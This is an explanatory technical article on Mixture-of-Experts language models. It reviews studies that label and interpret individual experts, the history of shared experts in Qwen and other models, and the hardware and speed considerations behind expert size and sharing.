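Even taken at face value, the result is weak evidence about the effect of splitting experts. Herbst and colleagues relate the scores to the activation ratio, which splitting leaves unchanged. In the table, the three MoE models with sparser routing also have smaller experts, so the effect of one could be mistaken for the effect of the other. Comparing OLMoE with gpt-oss-20b, another model in the study, could help to separate these effects, since both activate an eighth of their experts but gpt-oss-20b's experts have nearly three times as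 many neurons. However, the two models differ in training and overall size, and Herbst and colleagues do not analyse their results by expert size.

### One sentence for each expert

Herbst and colleagues then tried to describe whole experts. They ran 2 million tokens of text through three models in 32-token passages. For each expert, they ranked the passages by the largest update the expert made to the residual stream at any token.

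The researchers gave a language model 20 of each expert's top 40 passages, with the expert's tokens highlighted. They also listed the words that the expert's output made more likely at its strongest tokens. The model wrote a label of 3 to 12 words. A second run of the same model then read the label and 20 new passages, ten from the expert's own top 40 and ten on which other experts in the layer were active. It judged whether the highlighted tokens in each passage fitted the label.

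Researchers labelled every routed expert in eight layers of OLMoE, three of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and three of Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 1,100 experts in all. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and those for Qwen3 often exceeded 0.9. Some labels are very specific. One OLMoE expert promotes terms from role-playing games, and one Qwen3 expert responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

Other labels are less useful. In ERNIE's layer 4, the labels of experts 32, 38 and 60 all describe the middles of words in proper nouns and technical or scientific terms, so a reader couldn't use them to predict which of the three the router will pick. A few labels combine unrelated things, even though they are based on the passages where the expert is most active. One ERNIE expert is active on the word "for" and on digits in mathematical expressions, and another on numerical sequences and phrases about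 schools.

The study's failure cases show that a label can miss much of what an expert does. One OLMoE expert got a label about completing abbreviations, because "i.e." appeared in 11 of its 20 passages. The expert also completed file paths, web addresses and words such as "jungle". The label had a precision of 1.0 but a recall of 0.3.

As another check on the labels, Herbst and colleagues picked ten experts from each of three OLMoE layers and had a language model write 20 test cases for each expert from its label alone. Each case has a trigger, where the expert should be active, and a target, which the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". For each case, the researchers ranked all 64 experts in the layer by how much each one's output directly raised the target's score.

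In most cases, the labelled expert was among the top eight contributors. OLMoE activates only eight experts per token and the rest contribute nothing, so any active expert that helps the target at all is in the top eight. The result is still well above chance, since a random expert would be active only 12.5% of the time. The control is less informative because the labelled expert was inactive in 80% of cases on sentences written for other experts, while under an even load any expert is inactive for 87.5% of tokens.

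The test shows that text fitting a label tends to activate the expert with that label, but not what else activates that expert. Herbst and colleagues call their evidence causal, but they calculated contributions without removing any expert, so the test also doesn't measure whether an expert is replaceable.

### Narrow tasks and the tokens behind them

The conclusion that experts do narrow tasks also relies on a numerical measure. Herbst and colleagues grouped OLMoE's vocabulary into clusters of similar words, varying the number of clusters from 10 to 5,000. They used the 0-to-1 selectivity scale described earlier to compare each expert's mix of clusters with its layer's average, separately for the tokens the expert receives and the tokens its output promotes. The table gives the scores for three experts with 10 and with 5,000 clusters.

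| What the label describes | F1 of the label | Selectivity of tokens received | Selectivity of tokens promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing LaTeX brackets | 1.00 | 0.012 → 0.065 | 0.049 → 0.349 |
| Role-playing game mechanics | 0.82 | 0.028 → 0.102 | 0.106 → 0.417 |
| Asian and African names and places | 0.88 | 0.112 → 0.176 | 0.033 → 0.130 |

Experts in OLMoE's late layers were generally much more selective in what they promoted when measured with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues infer that these experts do precise tasks rather than cover broad domains, because they think experts covering broad domains would also score high with 10 clusters.

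But the 10 large clusters may not be domains. The paper's example consists of word stems such as "analys" and "synth", while clusters about economics or computing appear only among the 1,000. An expert specializing in economics could therefore score low with 10 clusters and high with 1,000. The measure also tends to rise with the number of clusters for any expert, because splitting a cluster can reveal differences but cannot hide them. The results show that late experts favour particular words, but they don't rule out specialization in broad domains.

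The LaTeX expert's label has a perfect score, yet the tokens the expert receives are almost an average sample of the layer's tokens, and Herbst and colleagues say that it receives all kinds. The role-playing expert also receives ordinary input, mostly common connecting words. If an expert's label has a perfect score but its input is ordinary, the label probably describes the expert's strongest outputs rather than most of its work.

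### Features that predict routing

Lasy and colleagues studied all of an expert's work by asking what makes the router select it. They used sparse autoencoders, extra networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Each direction is called a feature, and ideally it stands for one concept. If *x* is a vector from the residual stream, the autoencoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{Top}_s\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

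where $\mathrm{Top}_s$ keeps the *s* largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to *x* as possible. For OLMoE, *x* has 2,048 numbers and *z* has 32,768, of which 32 are non-zero for any token.

The features predicted routing well. In one layer of each model, classifiers used them to predict whether the router would select an expert, with an average F1 of 0.74 for OLMoE and 0.73 for gpt-oss-20b. Predictions from the current token alone scored 0.56 and 0.30, so routing depends heavily on context, especially in gpt-oss-20b.

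Lasy and colleagues then looked for the features that matter most to each expert. They started from the expert's margin, which is its raw score $r_i$ minus $\tau_i$, the score it must beat to be selected. The contribution of feature *f* is approximately

$$c_{if}(x) = z_f\, d_f^{\top}\, \nabla_x\left(r_i(x) - \tau_i(x)\right)$$

where $z_f$ is the strength of the feature and $d_f$ its direction. This estimates how far the margin would fall if the feature were absent. They preferred features whose positive contributions were larger, on average, when the router selected the expert than when it did not.

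If an expert has a single domain, its features should have similar meanings. To test this, Lasy and colleagues had a language model describe each feature, sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning, and counted how many clusters each expert's top 20 features occupied. The average was 10.8 in OLMoE's last layer and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b. A single-domain expert would occupy one cluster. If features fell into 50 equal clusters at random, the expected number would be

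$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

Experts therefore seem more coherent than random collections but far from single-purpose.

Both reference points are open to question. A broad domain such as medicine could occupy several of the 50 clusters, for example anatomy, drug names and the format of citations, so one cluster is a very strict standard. The chance figure is too high if the clusters are unequal in size. If five clusters held half of all features and the other 45 held the rest, random sets of 20 features would occupy only about 13.4 clusters on average. Shuffling the real features among experts would give a better baseline.

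The selection method may also make experts look more mixed than they are. It assigns each feature to only one expert, though several experts process every token. If eight experts all handled cooking, the method would have to divide the cooking features among them and fill the rest of each expert's list with features on other subjects.

In a separate check that did not depend on features, Lasy and colleagues compared the mix of sources in the tokens each gpt-oss-20b expert received with the mix in about 10 million tokens from the Pile. Some experts received GitHub or arXiv tokens at well above the average rate, but most expert-source pairs were at or below average. This makes experts dedicated to one source unlikely, although experts could still specialize in domains that appear in every source.

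### Longer descriptions and a harder test

Lasy and colleagues also used the features to describe experts in words. For each of an expert's top 45 features, they collected passages in which the feature was active, including some where the router selected the expert and some where it did not. A language model compared the passages and wrote one description of the expert.

Each expert's description was tested on 100 new passages. The expert was active in 15 of them, meaning that the router selected it for at least one token, however small its output, and inactive in the other 85. A second language model judged whether any highlighted token fitted the description in its context. The average F1 was 0.60 for OLMoE and 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b. Always answering "active" would score 0.26.

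The labelling method of Herbst and colleagues scored only 0.31 on OLMoE and 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b in the same test. On OLMoE, checking whether a highlighted token was among the 100 tokens the expert received most often scored higher, at 0.34. For 19% of OLMoE's experts, the labels were so narrow that they scored zero.

The language model that scored the passages seems a reasonable substitute for human judges. On 150 passages, it agreed with the judges 86% of the time, and they agreed with one another 81% of the time.

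But the higher scores come partly from longer descriptions. Going from 25 to 45 features added about 90 tokens to the average description and only about 0.03 to the score. The description of one gpt-oss-20b expert covers bruises and other injuries, code and legal citations, the last parts of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. If readability requires a short description, such a list is evidence that the expert isn't readable, even when the list is accurate.

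### How both studies can be right

Both studies described experts in OLMoE, but they gave the scorer different things to predict.

| | Herbst and colleagues | Lasy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Passages on which the expert is active | 10, all among its strongest 40 | 15, with no minimum strength |
| Passages for comparison | 10, from other experts | 85, in which the router never picks the expert |
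| F1 for always answering "yes" | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| What counts as a match | Highlighted tokens that fit the label | Highlighted tokens that fit in context |

A smaller share of passages on which the expert is active can by itself lower a score sharply. Suppose a label correctly fits 80% of the active passages and wrongly fits 20% of the inactive ones. In a test with ten of each, it fits eight active passages and two inactive ones, so its F1 is 0.80. In a test with 15 active and 85 inactive passages, it fits 12 active and 17 inactive ones, and its F1 falls to 0.55 even though both percentages are unchanged.

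That cannot explain the whole drop from above 0.8 to 0.31. The stricter scorer, the different language models and the choice of passages probably all contributed. The passages matter because each study examined a different part of an expert's input. An OLMoE expert processes about 250,000 of every 2 million tokens. Its 40 strongest passages contain 1,280 tokens, so they cover at most 0.5% of what it processes.

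A hypothetical expert shows how much this can matter. Of the 1,000 tokens it receives, 40 are at the ends of LaTeX expressions, and it makes an update of size 5 for each. The other 960 come from 12 unrelated uses, with 80 tokens per use and an update of size 1 for each token. No other expert receives tokens of any of these kinds.

| Description | F1 on the strongest passages | F1 on all tokens received |
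|---|---|---|
| "Closes LaTeX brackets" | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| A list of all 13 uses | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 40 strongest tokens all come from LaTeX, so the short label looks perfect. Across all tokens, the label has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.04. It correctly describes the expert's peak use, while the list describes its typical use. OLMoE's real LaTeX expert, which has a perfect label and a nearly average mix of tokens, may well resemble this one.

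Someone who wants to know why a model closed a bracket correctly can use the short label, but anyone who wants to remove the expert needs to know about the other 12 uses, which account for 83% of the invented expert's total output. Researchers could connect the two descriptions by sampling passages at every level of output strength and scoring the label separately at each level. A label that remained accurate at low strength would be good evidence that the expert has a single function.

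### What this implies for small experts

Neither study varied expert size while keeping the rest of the model fixed. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored highest in the labelling study, but it has both the sparsest routing and the smallest experts of the three models, so the study cannot separate the effect of expert size from that of sparse routing.

The two models that Lasy and colleagues studied are a slightly better comparison because they have the same activation ratio, one-eighth. OLMoE has 64 experts per layer with 1,024 neurons each, and gpt-oss-20b has 32 with 2,880 each. OLMoE's descriptions scored higher (0.60 against 0.49), as expected if smaller experts are easier to read. But the number of topic clusters per expert was almost the same (10.8 and 11.3), and it should have differed more if expert size had a clear effect.

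Lasy and colleagues think OLMoE scored higher because it is a smaller model with simpler routing and because its autoencoders reconstruct the vectors better. The second reason is doubtful, because the descriptions scored between 0.58 and 0.63 in every layer tested, even though the autoencoders missed 0.7% of the variance in one of OLMoE's early layers and 22% in its last. Model size and expert size remain plausible explanations.

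Using far more experts might make a clearer difference. Lasy and colleagues cite Park and colleagues' Monet, a model designed to be interpretable, as evidence that routing becomes more monosemantic with many more experts. They add that a similar approach by Yang and colleagues needs more experts than is compute-efficient, and more than good open models usually have. Splitting experts may therefore improve readability only when it produces more experts than developers would otherwise choose.

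### Reading a shared expert

Shared experts have received much less attention. Two of the MoE models in the probing study have them, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B with two per layer and GLM-4.7-Flash with one. Herbst and colleagues include them in the total number of experts, but their labels for ERNIE cover only the 64 routed experts in each layer. They do not say whether the search for the best probe included shared experts. Lasy and colleagues studied two models without shared experts and left them to future work.

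Neither labelling method would work on a shared expert without changes, because both need passages where the expert is inactive. Researchers could instead compare passages where its output is large with passages where it is small, or train a sparse autoencoder on its output and label the autoencoder's features.

Researchers could also probe the neurons in a shared expert. Because a shared expert processes every token, its neurons are under the same pressure to respond to several rare concepts as those in an ordinary feed-forward block. If neurons in routed experts are less polysemantic because routing is sparse, neurons in shared experts should be about as polysemantic as ordinary ones. Probing shared and routed experts in the same model, on the same tokens, would test this prediction and the explanation behind it.

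Existing studies measure how much models use shared experts, not what the experts mean. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Ying, Lin and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much each neuron contributed to the words of a model's answer and kept the top 0.1%. In models with shared experts, the ten experts that most often contained these neurons on MMLU were all shared. Shared experts also made up an unusually large share of the experts that recurred across tasks, and Ying and colleagues call them "common capacity hubs".

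This fits the idea that shared experts hold common knowledge, but the measure is biased towards them because they contribute to every token at full weight. They would rank high even if they held a random sample of the model's knowledge.

*Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* claims that shared experts in Qwen1.5-MoE handle general work such as recognizing entities and parsing syntax, while routed experts add specialized facts. The paper supports this by switching off parts of the model and counting how often the correct answer was among the model's ten most likely next tokens.

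| Experts left on in Qwen1.5-MoE | Correct answer in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Top routed expert only | 0% |
| Shared only | 3% |
| Shared and second-ranked routed expert | 4% |
| Shared and top routed expert | 82% |
| Shared and all four routed experts | 85% |

The model clearly needs both its shared experts and the top routed expert for this task. But the results would be the same if the shared experts supplied half of every fact and no grammar. To support the claimed division of work, researchers would need to show that switching off the shared experts harms entity recognition more than it harms recall of facts. *MoE Lens* assumes a similar division and therefore concentrates on the routed experts.

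Results from a different kind of model hint that common work tends to gather in one expert. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) splits ordinary feed-forward blocks into many experts to make them easier to interpret. The models learned on their own to send every token to one expert, while the others specialized in a wide range of themes and linguistic patterns. OLMoE's developers had said they would prefer this kind of learned sharing. The paper also describes a simple way to train such models without a shared expert, which researchers could use to compare how readable the other experts are with and without one.

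## Qwen3's removal of shared experts and other developers' choices

Qwen used shared experts in its first MoE models, left them out of Qwen3 in May 2025, and included one again in Qwen3-Next four months later. Qwen gave no reason when it described the removal, and it changed several other things at the same time, so the removal may not be a judgment against this half of DeepSeekMoE's design, even though the team had used it for over a year.

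### From eight shared experts to none, then one

| Model | Date | Routed experts | Active routed experts | Shared experts | Activation ratio | Shared part of active expert parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | February 2024 | 60 | 4 | 4 | 0.067 | 1/2 |
| Qwen2-57B-A14B | July 2024 | 64 | 8 | 8 | 0.125 | 1/2 |
| Qwen3, both MoE sizes | May 2025 | 128 | 8 | 0 | 0.063 | 0 |
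| Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | 512 | 10 | 1 | 0.020 | 1/11 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | 512 | 10 | 1 | 0.020 | 1/11 |

The last column assumes that shared and routed experts are the same size.

In its announcement of Qwen1.5-MoE, Qwen called shared experts a growing trend. It described them as a generalization of ordinary routing, since setting their number to zero gives a conventional layer. It also credited them with a substantial part of the model's inference speed, which was 1.74 times that of the dense model Qwen1.5-7B. That comparison cannot isolate their contribution, because a model with 2.7 billion active parameters should be faster than one with 7.7 billion anyway.

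Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2 Technical Report*, gave a reason closer to DeepSeek's, which was that shared experts would serve many tasks and leave the others for selective use. They justified small experts by saying that these allow more combinations. But sharing experts reduces the number of combinations, as it did in DeepSeekMoE. With 8 experts shared, the router picks 8 of the other 64, which allows 4.4 billion combinations. If it had picked all 16 active experts from the full 72, there would have been about 4 quadrillion.

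Qwen followed the same approach in Qwen2.5-Turbo and Qwen2.5-Plus, which it offered only as an online service, according to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024).

Qwen3 kept small experts but dropped the shared ones. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) mentions the removal in one sentence, and the next says that Qwen3 adopted pooled load balancing "to encourage expert specialization". The report then attributes substantial improvements to the architectural and training changes together. Its architecture section doesn't explain why shared experts were removed or compare models with and without them.

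### What others have inferred

The published benchmarks cannot isolate the effect of removing shared experts. Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 71.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, while Qwen2.5-Plus scored 62.8% with more total parameters (271 billion) and more active ones (37 billion). The team attributes the gains of its new MoE models to a better architecture, more training tokens and better training strategies, and the absence of shared experts is only one part of the architecture.

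Comparing Qwen3 with the older Qwen2-57B-A14B is no easier. Qwen3 has twice as many routed experts and half the activation ratio. Qwen2-57B-A14B started from the weights of a dense model, Qwen2-7B, and was then trained on 4.5 trillion tokens, while Qwen3 was trained on about 36 trillion.

*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* suggests that the two changes to the MoE layer are connected, because pooled balancing lets common abilities form among Qwen3's routed experts and so removes the need for an expert reserved for them. This is reasonable, since a router that must balance its load only over a whole batch has more freedom to send common material to a few experts. The generalist routed experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B do not clearly support the idea, however, because the committee study also found such experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has shared experts.

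Qwen's own experiments on balancing do not support the connection either. Qiu and colleagues tested pooled balancing only in models with four shared experts. They found that it helps in those models, but did not test whether it makes shared experts unnecessary.

Commentators have also suggested that the team removed shared experts because they did not improve quality significantly and made it harder to speed up inference. Both reasons are plausible, but the team gave neither when it announced the change.

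The survey also proposes an experiment to test its explanation. Researchers would train three models on the same data with equal computation: one with a shared expert, one with pooled balancing and no shared expert, and one with DeepSeek's adjustable biases and no shared expert. They would then measure how similar the experts are and how much routing depends on the subject. To isolate the effect of the shared expert, the first model would also have to use pooled balancing.

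### The shared expert returns with a gate

The Decoder (2025) reported the release of Qwen3-Next on 14 September 2025. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next*, a repost of the team's announcement, describes a new layer with 512 experts in total, of which ten routed experts and one shared expert are active per token. NVIDIA instead counts 512 routed experts plus the shared one. The stated aim of "maximizing resource usage without hurting performance" applies to the whole layer, and the announcement reports no test of the shared expert.

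Qwen kept pooled balancing in Qwen3-Next and reports that, with it, adding experts while holding the number of active ones constant steadily lowered the training loss. Qwen also brought back a shared expert, which suggests that pooled balancing had not made shared experts redundant, though Qwen may have done so for speed.

The new shared expert also does much less of the layer's expert computation, about 9% in Qwen3-Next compared with half in Qwen2. That is close to the 8.3% that worked best in Tian and colleagues' larger training runs. Qwen might therefore have been right to drop shared experts that were too large in Qwen3 and to add a small one in Qwen3-Next. Qwen has not offered this explanation, but it would make the two decisions consistent.

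Qwen3-Next also controls the shared expert's weight. In the formula given by *SlimQwen* (2026), a study of how to shrink such models, the layer's output before the residual connection is

$$\sum_{i \in S_t} g_{i,t}\,\mathrm{FFN}_i(u_t) + \sigma(u_t^{\top} w)\,\mathrm{FFN}_{\text{shared}}(u_t)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of selected experts, and the softmax runs only over their scores, so the gates $g_{i,t}$ sum to one. The vector *w* is learned, and the sigmoid σ turns the dot product of *w* and the token's vector into a weight between 0 and 1. A product of 0 gives the shared expert a weight of 0.5, and a product of −3 gives it about 0.05. The model still runs the shared expert on every token, but it can scale its output to nearly zero.

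In DeepSeekMoE, the shared expert has a fixed weight of 1, while the routed experts' combined weight can be as low as 0.11. Qwen3-Next prevents such an imbalance between the gates, although the experts' outputs can still differ in size. Li and colleagues found that shared experts slow the specialization of routing in models with the older weighting, so their tests would be worth repeating on Qwen3-Next's design.

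The gate could also help researchers label a shared expert, by letting them compare tokens that have a high gate weight with tokens that have a low one. They would still have to multiply the weight by the length of the expert's output vector, since a large output can make up for a small weight.

Later Qwen models kept the shared expert. A contributor to SGLang, a program for running language models, describes one in Qwen3.5 (zhentaocc (2026), in *Enable share expert fusion with router experts for Qwen3.5 BF16 & FP8*). Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which previews the architecture of Qwen4, has the same expert counts as Qwen3-Next, according to SemiAnalysis. It also has a 51-billion-parameter table of 20 million embeddings for two- and three-token sequences, which the model looks up instead of computing. If the table stores some of the phrase-level knowledge that experts would otherwise hold, Qwen's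 experts will be even harder to compare across generations.

### How other developers chose

Outside Qwen, nearly all recent designs activate several fairly small experts, but they differ on sharing.

| Model | Date of model or report | Routed experts | Active routed experts | Shared experts | Activation ratio | Developer's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 384 | 8 | 1 | 0.021 | – |
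| gpt-oss-20b | 2025 | 32 | 4 | 0 | 0.125 | – |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 2026 | 64 | 8 | 1 | 0.125 | Models without one tended to do worse |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 2026 | 128 | 8 | 1, three times as wide | 0.063 | – |
| Mellum 2 | May 2026 | 64 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | – |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | 512 | 10 | 1 | 0.020 | – |

A dash means the source of the counts gives no reason. The figures for Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b are from *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026). ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs* lists Kimi K2, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3 among the models with a shared expert.

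Gemma 4's single shared expert has 2,112 neurons, three times as many as each routed expert's 704, and accounts for 27% of the expert computation per token. A count of shared experts can therefore be misleading unless their size is also given.

*Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026), from Tencent, reports that models without a shared expert tended to underperform those with at least one, and that adding more shared experts brought only marginal improvements or fluctuations. Its architecture section gives no figures for these comparisons. Zhao and colleagues, who called shared experts "essential", also worked at Tencent, so the two findings may not be independent.

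*Mellum2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding model from JetBrains, which makes software for programmers. The model follows Qwen3's design and has no shared expert, but the architecture section does not explain why it omits one. OLMoE's developers tested a shared expert and found that it slightly reduced quality. Their result is compatible with Tencent's if the true effect is small, because a small effect could be positive in one setup and negative in another.

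### Computing while tokens travel

A shared expert can make a model faster when its experts are spread over many chips. Each chip must send its tokens' vectors to the chips that hold their routed experts and wait for the results to come back. Each chip can also keep its own copy of the shared expert and run it on those tokens while their vectors are in transit.

Suppose that sending tokens to eight routed experts takes 4 milliseconds, running the experts takes 4, and returning the results takes another 4. A shared expert takes half a millisecond and can run during the first transfer, so the layer still finishes in 12 milliseconds. If the ninth expert is routed instead, each step takes an eighth longer and the layer takes 13.5 milliseconds. Both layers do the same amount of computation, but the one with the shared expert takes 11% less time. Real savings depend on where the experts are, since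 two experts on the same chip need only one transfer. Rajbhandari and colleagues' Residual-MoE also gained its speed by reducing communication.

The important delay is the time chips spend waiting for data with nothing to compute, which *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* calls exposed communication. The survey describes ScMoE, a design that reduces this time further. Its routed experts work on a vector from the preceding layer, so their tokens can travel while the current layer runs an always-active path. The 560-billion-parameter LongCat-Flash uses this design. The always-active path is valuable here because it gives the chips work while tokens travel, regardless of what knowledge it contains.

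The advantage disappears if the whole model fits on one chip. JetBrains designed Mellum 2 to run on a single GPU, so tokens don't have to move between GPUs and a shared expert would only add work. NVIDIA stresses that Qwen3-Next's speed depends heavily on communication between GPUs. This may explain why Qwen3-Next has a shared expert and Mellum 2 doesn't, but other models don't follow the same pattern. Qwen3-235B-A22B is far too large for most single GPUs and has no shared expert, while Gemma 4 26B-A4B is small and has one.

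Shared experts can also slow down a model because of how the software runs them. A GPU runs small programs called kernels, each of which takes time to start, and a shared expert that runs separately from the routed ones needs extra kernels. For Qwen3.5 on AMD chips, zhentaocc removed this delay by treating the shared expert as one more selected expert, so that a single operation handles all of them. The method requires the shared expert to be the same size as a routed one, so it would not work for Gemma 4 without changes. The slowdown from a shared expert can thus depend on how much work has gone into the code.

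### Why very small experts waste hardware

GPUs are fastest at multiplying large matrices. The size of each expert's matrix multiplication depends on how many tokens the expert receives and how many neurons it has. In a batch of 4,096 tokens with an even load, an expert receives 512 tokens whether the layer activates 2 of 16 experts or 8 of 64. Splitting experts into smaller ones this way therefore leaves the number of tokens per expert unchanged, but the GPU has to do more multiplications with narrower matrices. Sparser routing reduces the number of tokens per expert, to only 80 when 10 of 512 experts are active.

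The problem is worse when a model generates text, because it then processes one token per user at a time. Suppose 64 people use a model with 512 routed experts per layer, ten of which are active for each token. If each token's experts were chosen at random, the 64 tokens would use about 367 different experts, with fewer than two tokens per expert on average. The GPU would have to read over 70% of the layer's routed expert parameters from memory to do very little arithmetic with them. In contrast, it can read a shared expert's parameters once and use them for all 64 tokens, which is another reason, unrelated to specialization, to include a shared expert.

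Hardware also restricts the exact size of an expert. Kojic and colleagues required every matrix dimension in Mellum 2 to be divisible by 128, because other sizes can make a computation take up to twice as long. Each expert has 896 neurons, or 7 times 128. They limited each layer to 64 experts because more would not have fitted in the GPU's memory. Activating two experts instead of eight made the model about 1.5 times as fast, but they kept eight because quality was better.

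These limits may explain why developers use larger experts than studies of model quality recommend. Liew and colleagues defined granularity as vector length divided by neurons per expert, and found that the best values were 4 in their larger model and 8 in their smaller one.

| Model | Length of token's vector | Neurons per routed expert | Granularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-A13B | 4,096 | 3,072 | 1.3 |
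| Qwen2-57B-A14B | 3,584 | 2,560 | 1.4 |
| Mellum 2 | 2,304 | 896 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | 768 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 2,560 | 640 | 4.0 |

Only the newest model reaches the recommended range. The others probably lose little by staying below it. In Liew and colleagues' larger model, going from 2 to 4 lowered the loss by about 1%, and a developer could easily prefer a faster model to that improvement. Qwen's models have moved towards smaller experts, so hardware has not stopped the trend.

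### Adoption as evidence

The wide adoption of small experts is good evidence that they improve models at an acceptable cost, because developers spend large sums on training and have a strong reason to avoid designs that raise the loss. It is much weaker evidence about whether people can understand the experts. Developers do not select for that, and the reasons they give for their choices are quality, speed, memory and flexibility.

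Choosing designs for quality favours readable experts only if models with more readable experts also perform better, which can't be assumed. EMO's experts specialized by subject far more than those of its ordinary counterpart, but the complete models performed about equally well, so benchmark scores alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer either.

Developers do sometimes mention specialization. Qwen gave it as the reason for pooled balancing, though its evidence concerns routing selectivity. Kojic and colleagues claim that repeating high-quality data up to four times sharpens specialization, but they report no measurement of it alongside the claim. There is reason for caution, because in Jha and colleagues' tests with repeated data, experts became harder to replace while the model got worse.

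A model's configuration also reveals little about what each expert contributes. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which normally activates ten routed experts per token. Using five instead, without retraining, lowered accuracy on 2,000 test items from 89.45% to 87.35%. A variant that also used five reached 88.90%, statistically indistinguishable from the full model. On this test, the model evidently loses little accuracy without each token's five lower-ranked experts.

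The choices are also not independent. Qwen adopted shared experts partly because others were doing so, as it acknowledged in its first two descriptions. JetBrains built Mellum 2 on the Qwen3 recipe, which had no shared expert. Counting the models on each side would therefore give too much weight to the most copied designs.

Qwen3 shows that a strong model can do without shared experts. In Qwen's own evaluation, Qwen3-235B-A22B outperformed DeepSeek-V3, which has a shared expert, on 14 of 15 benchmarks with about a third of the total parameters. Only a second training run could show whether adding a shared expert would have made Qwen3 stronger.
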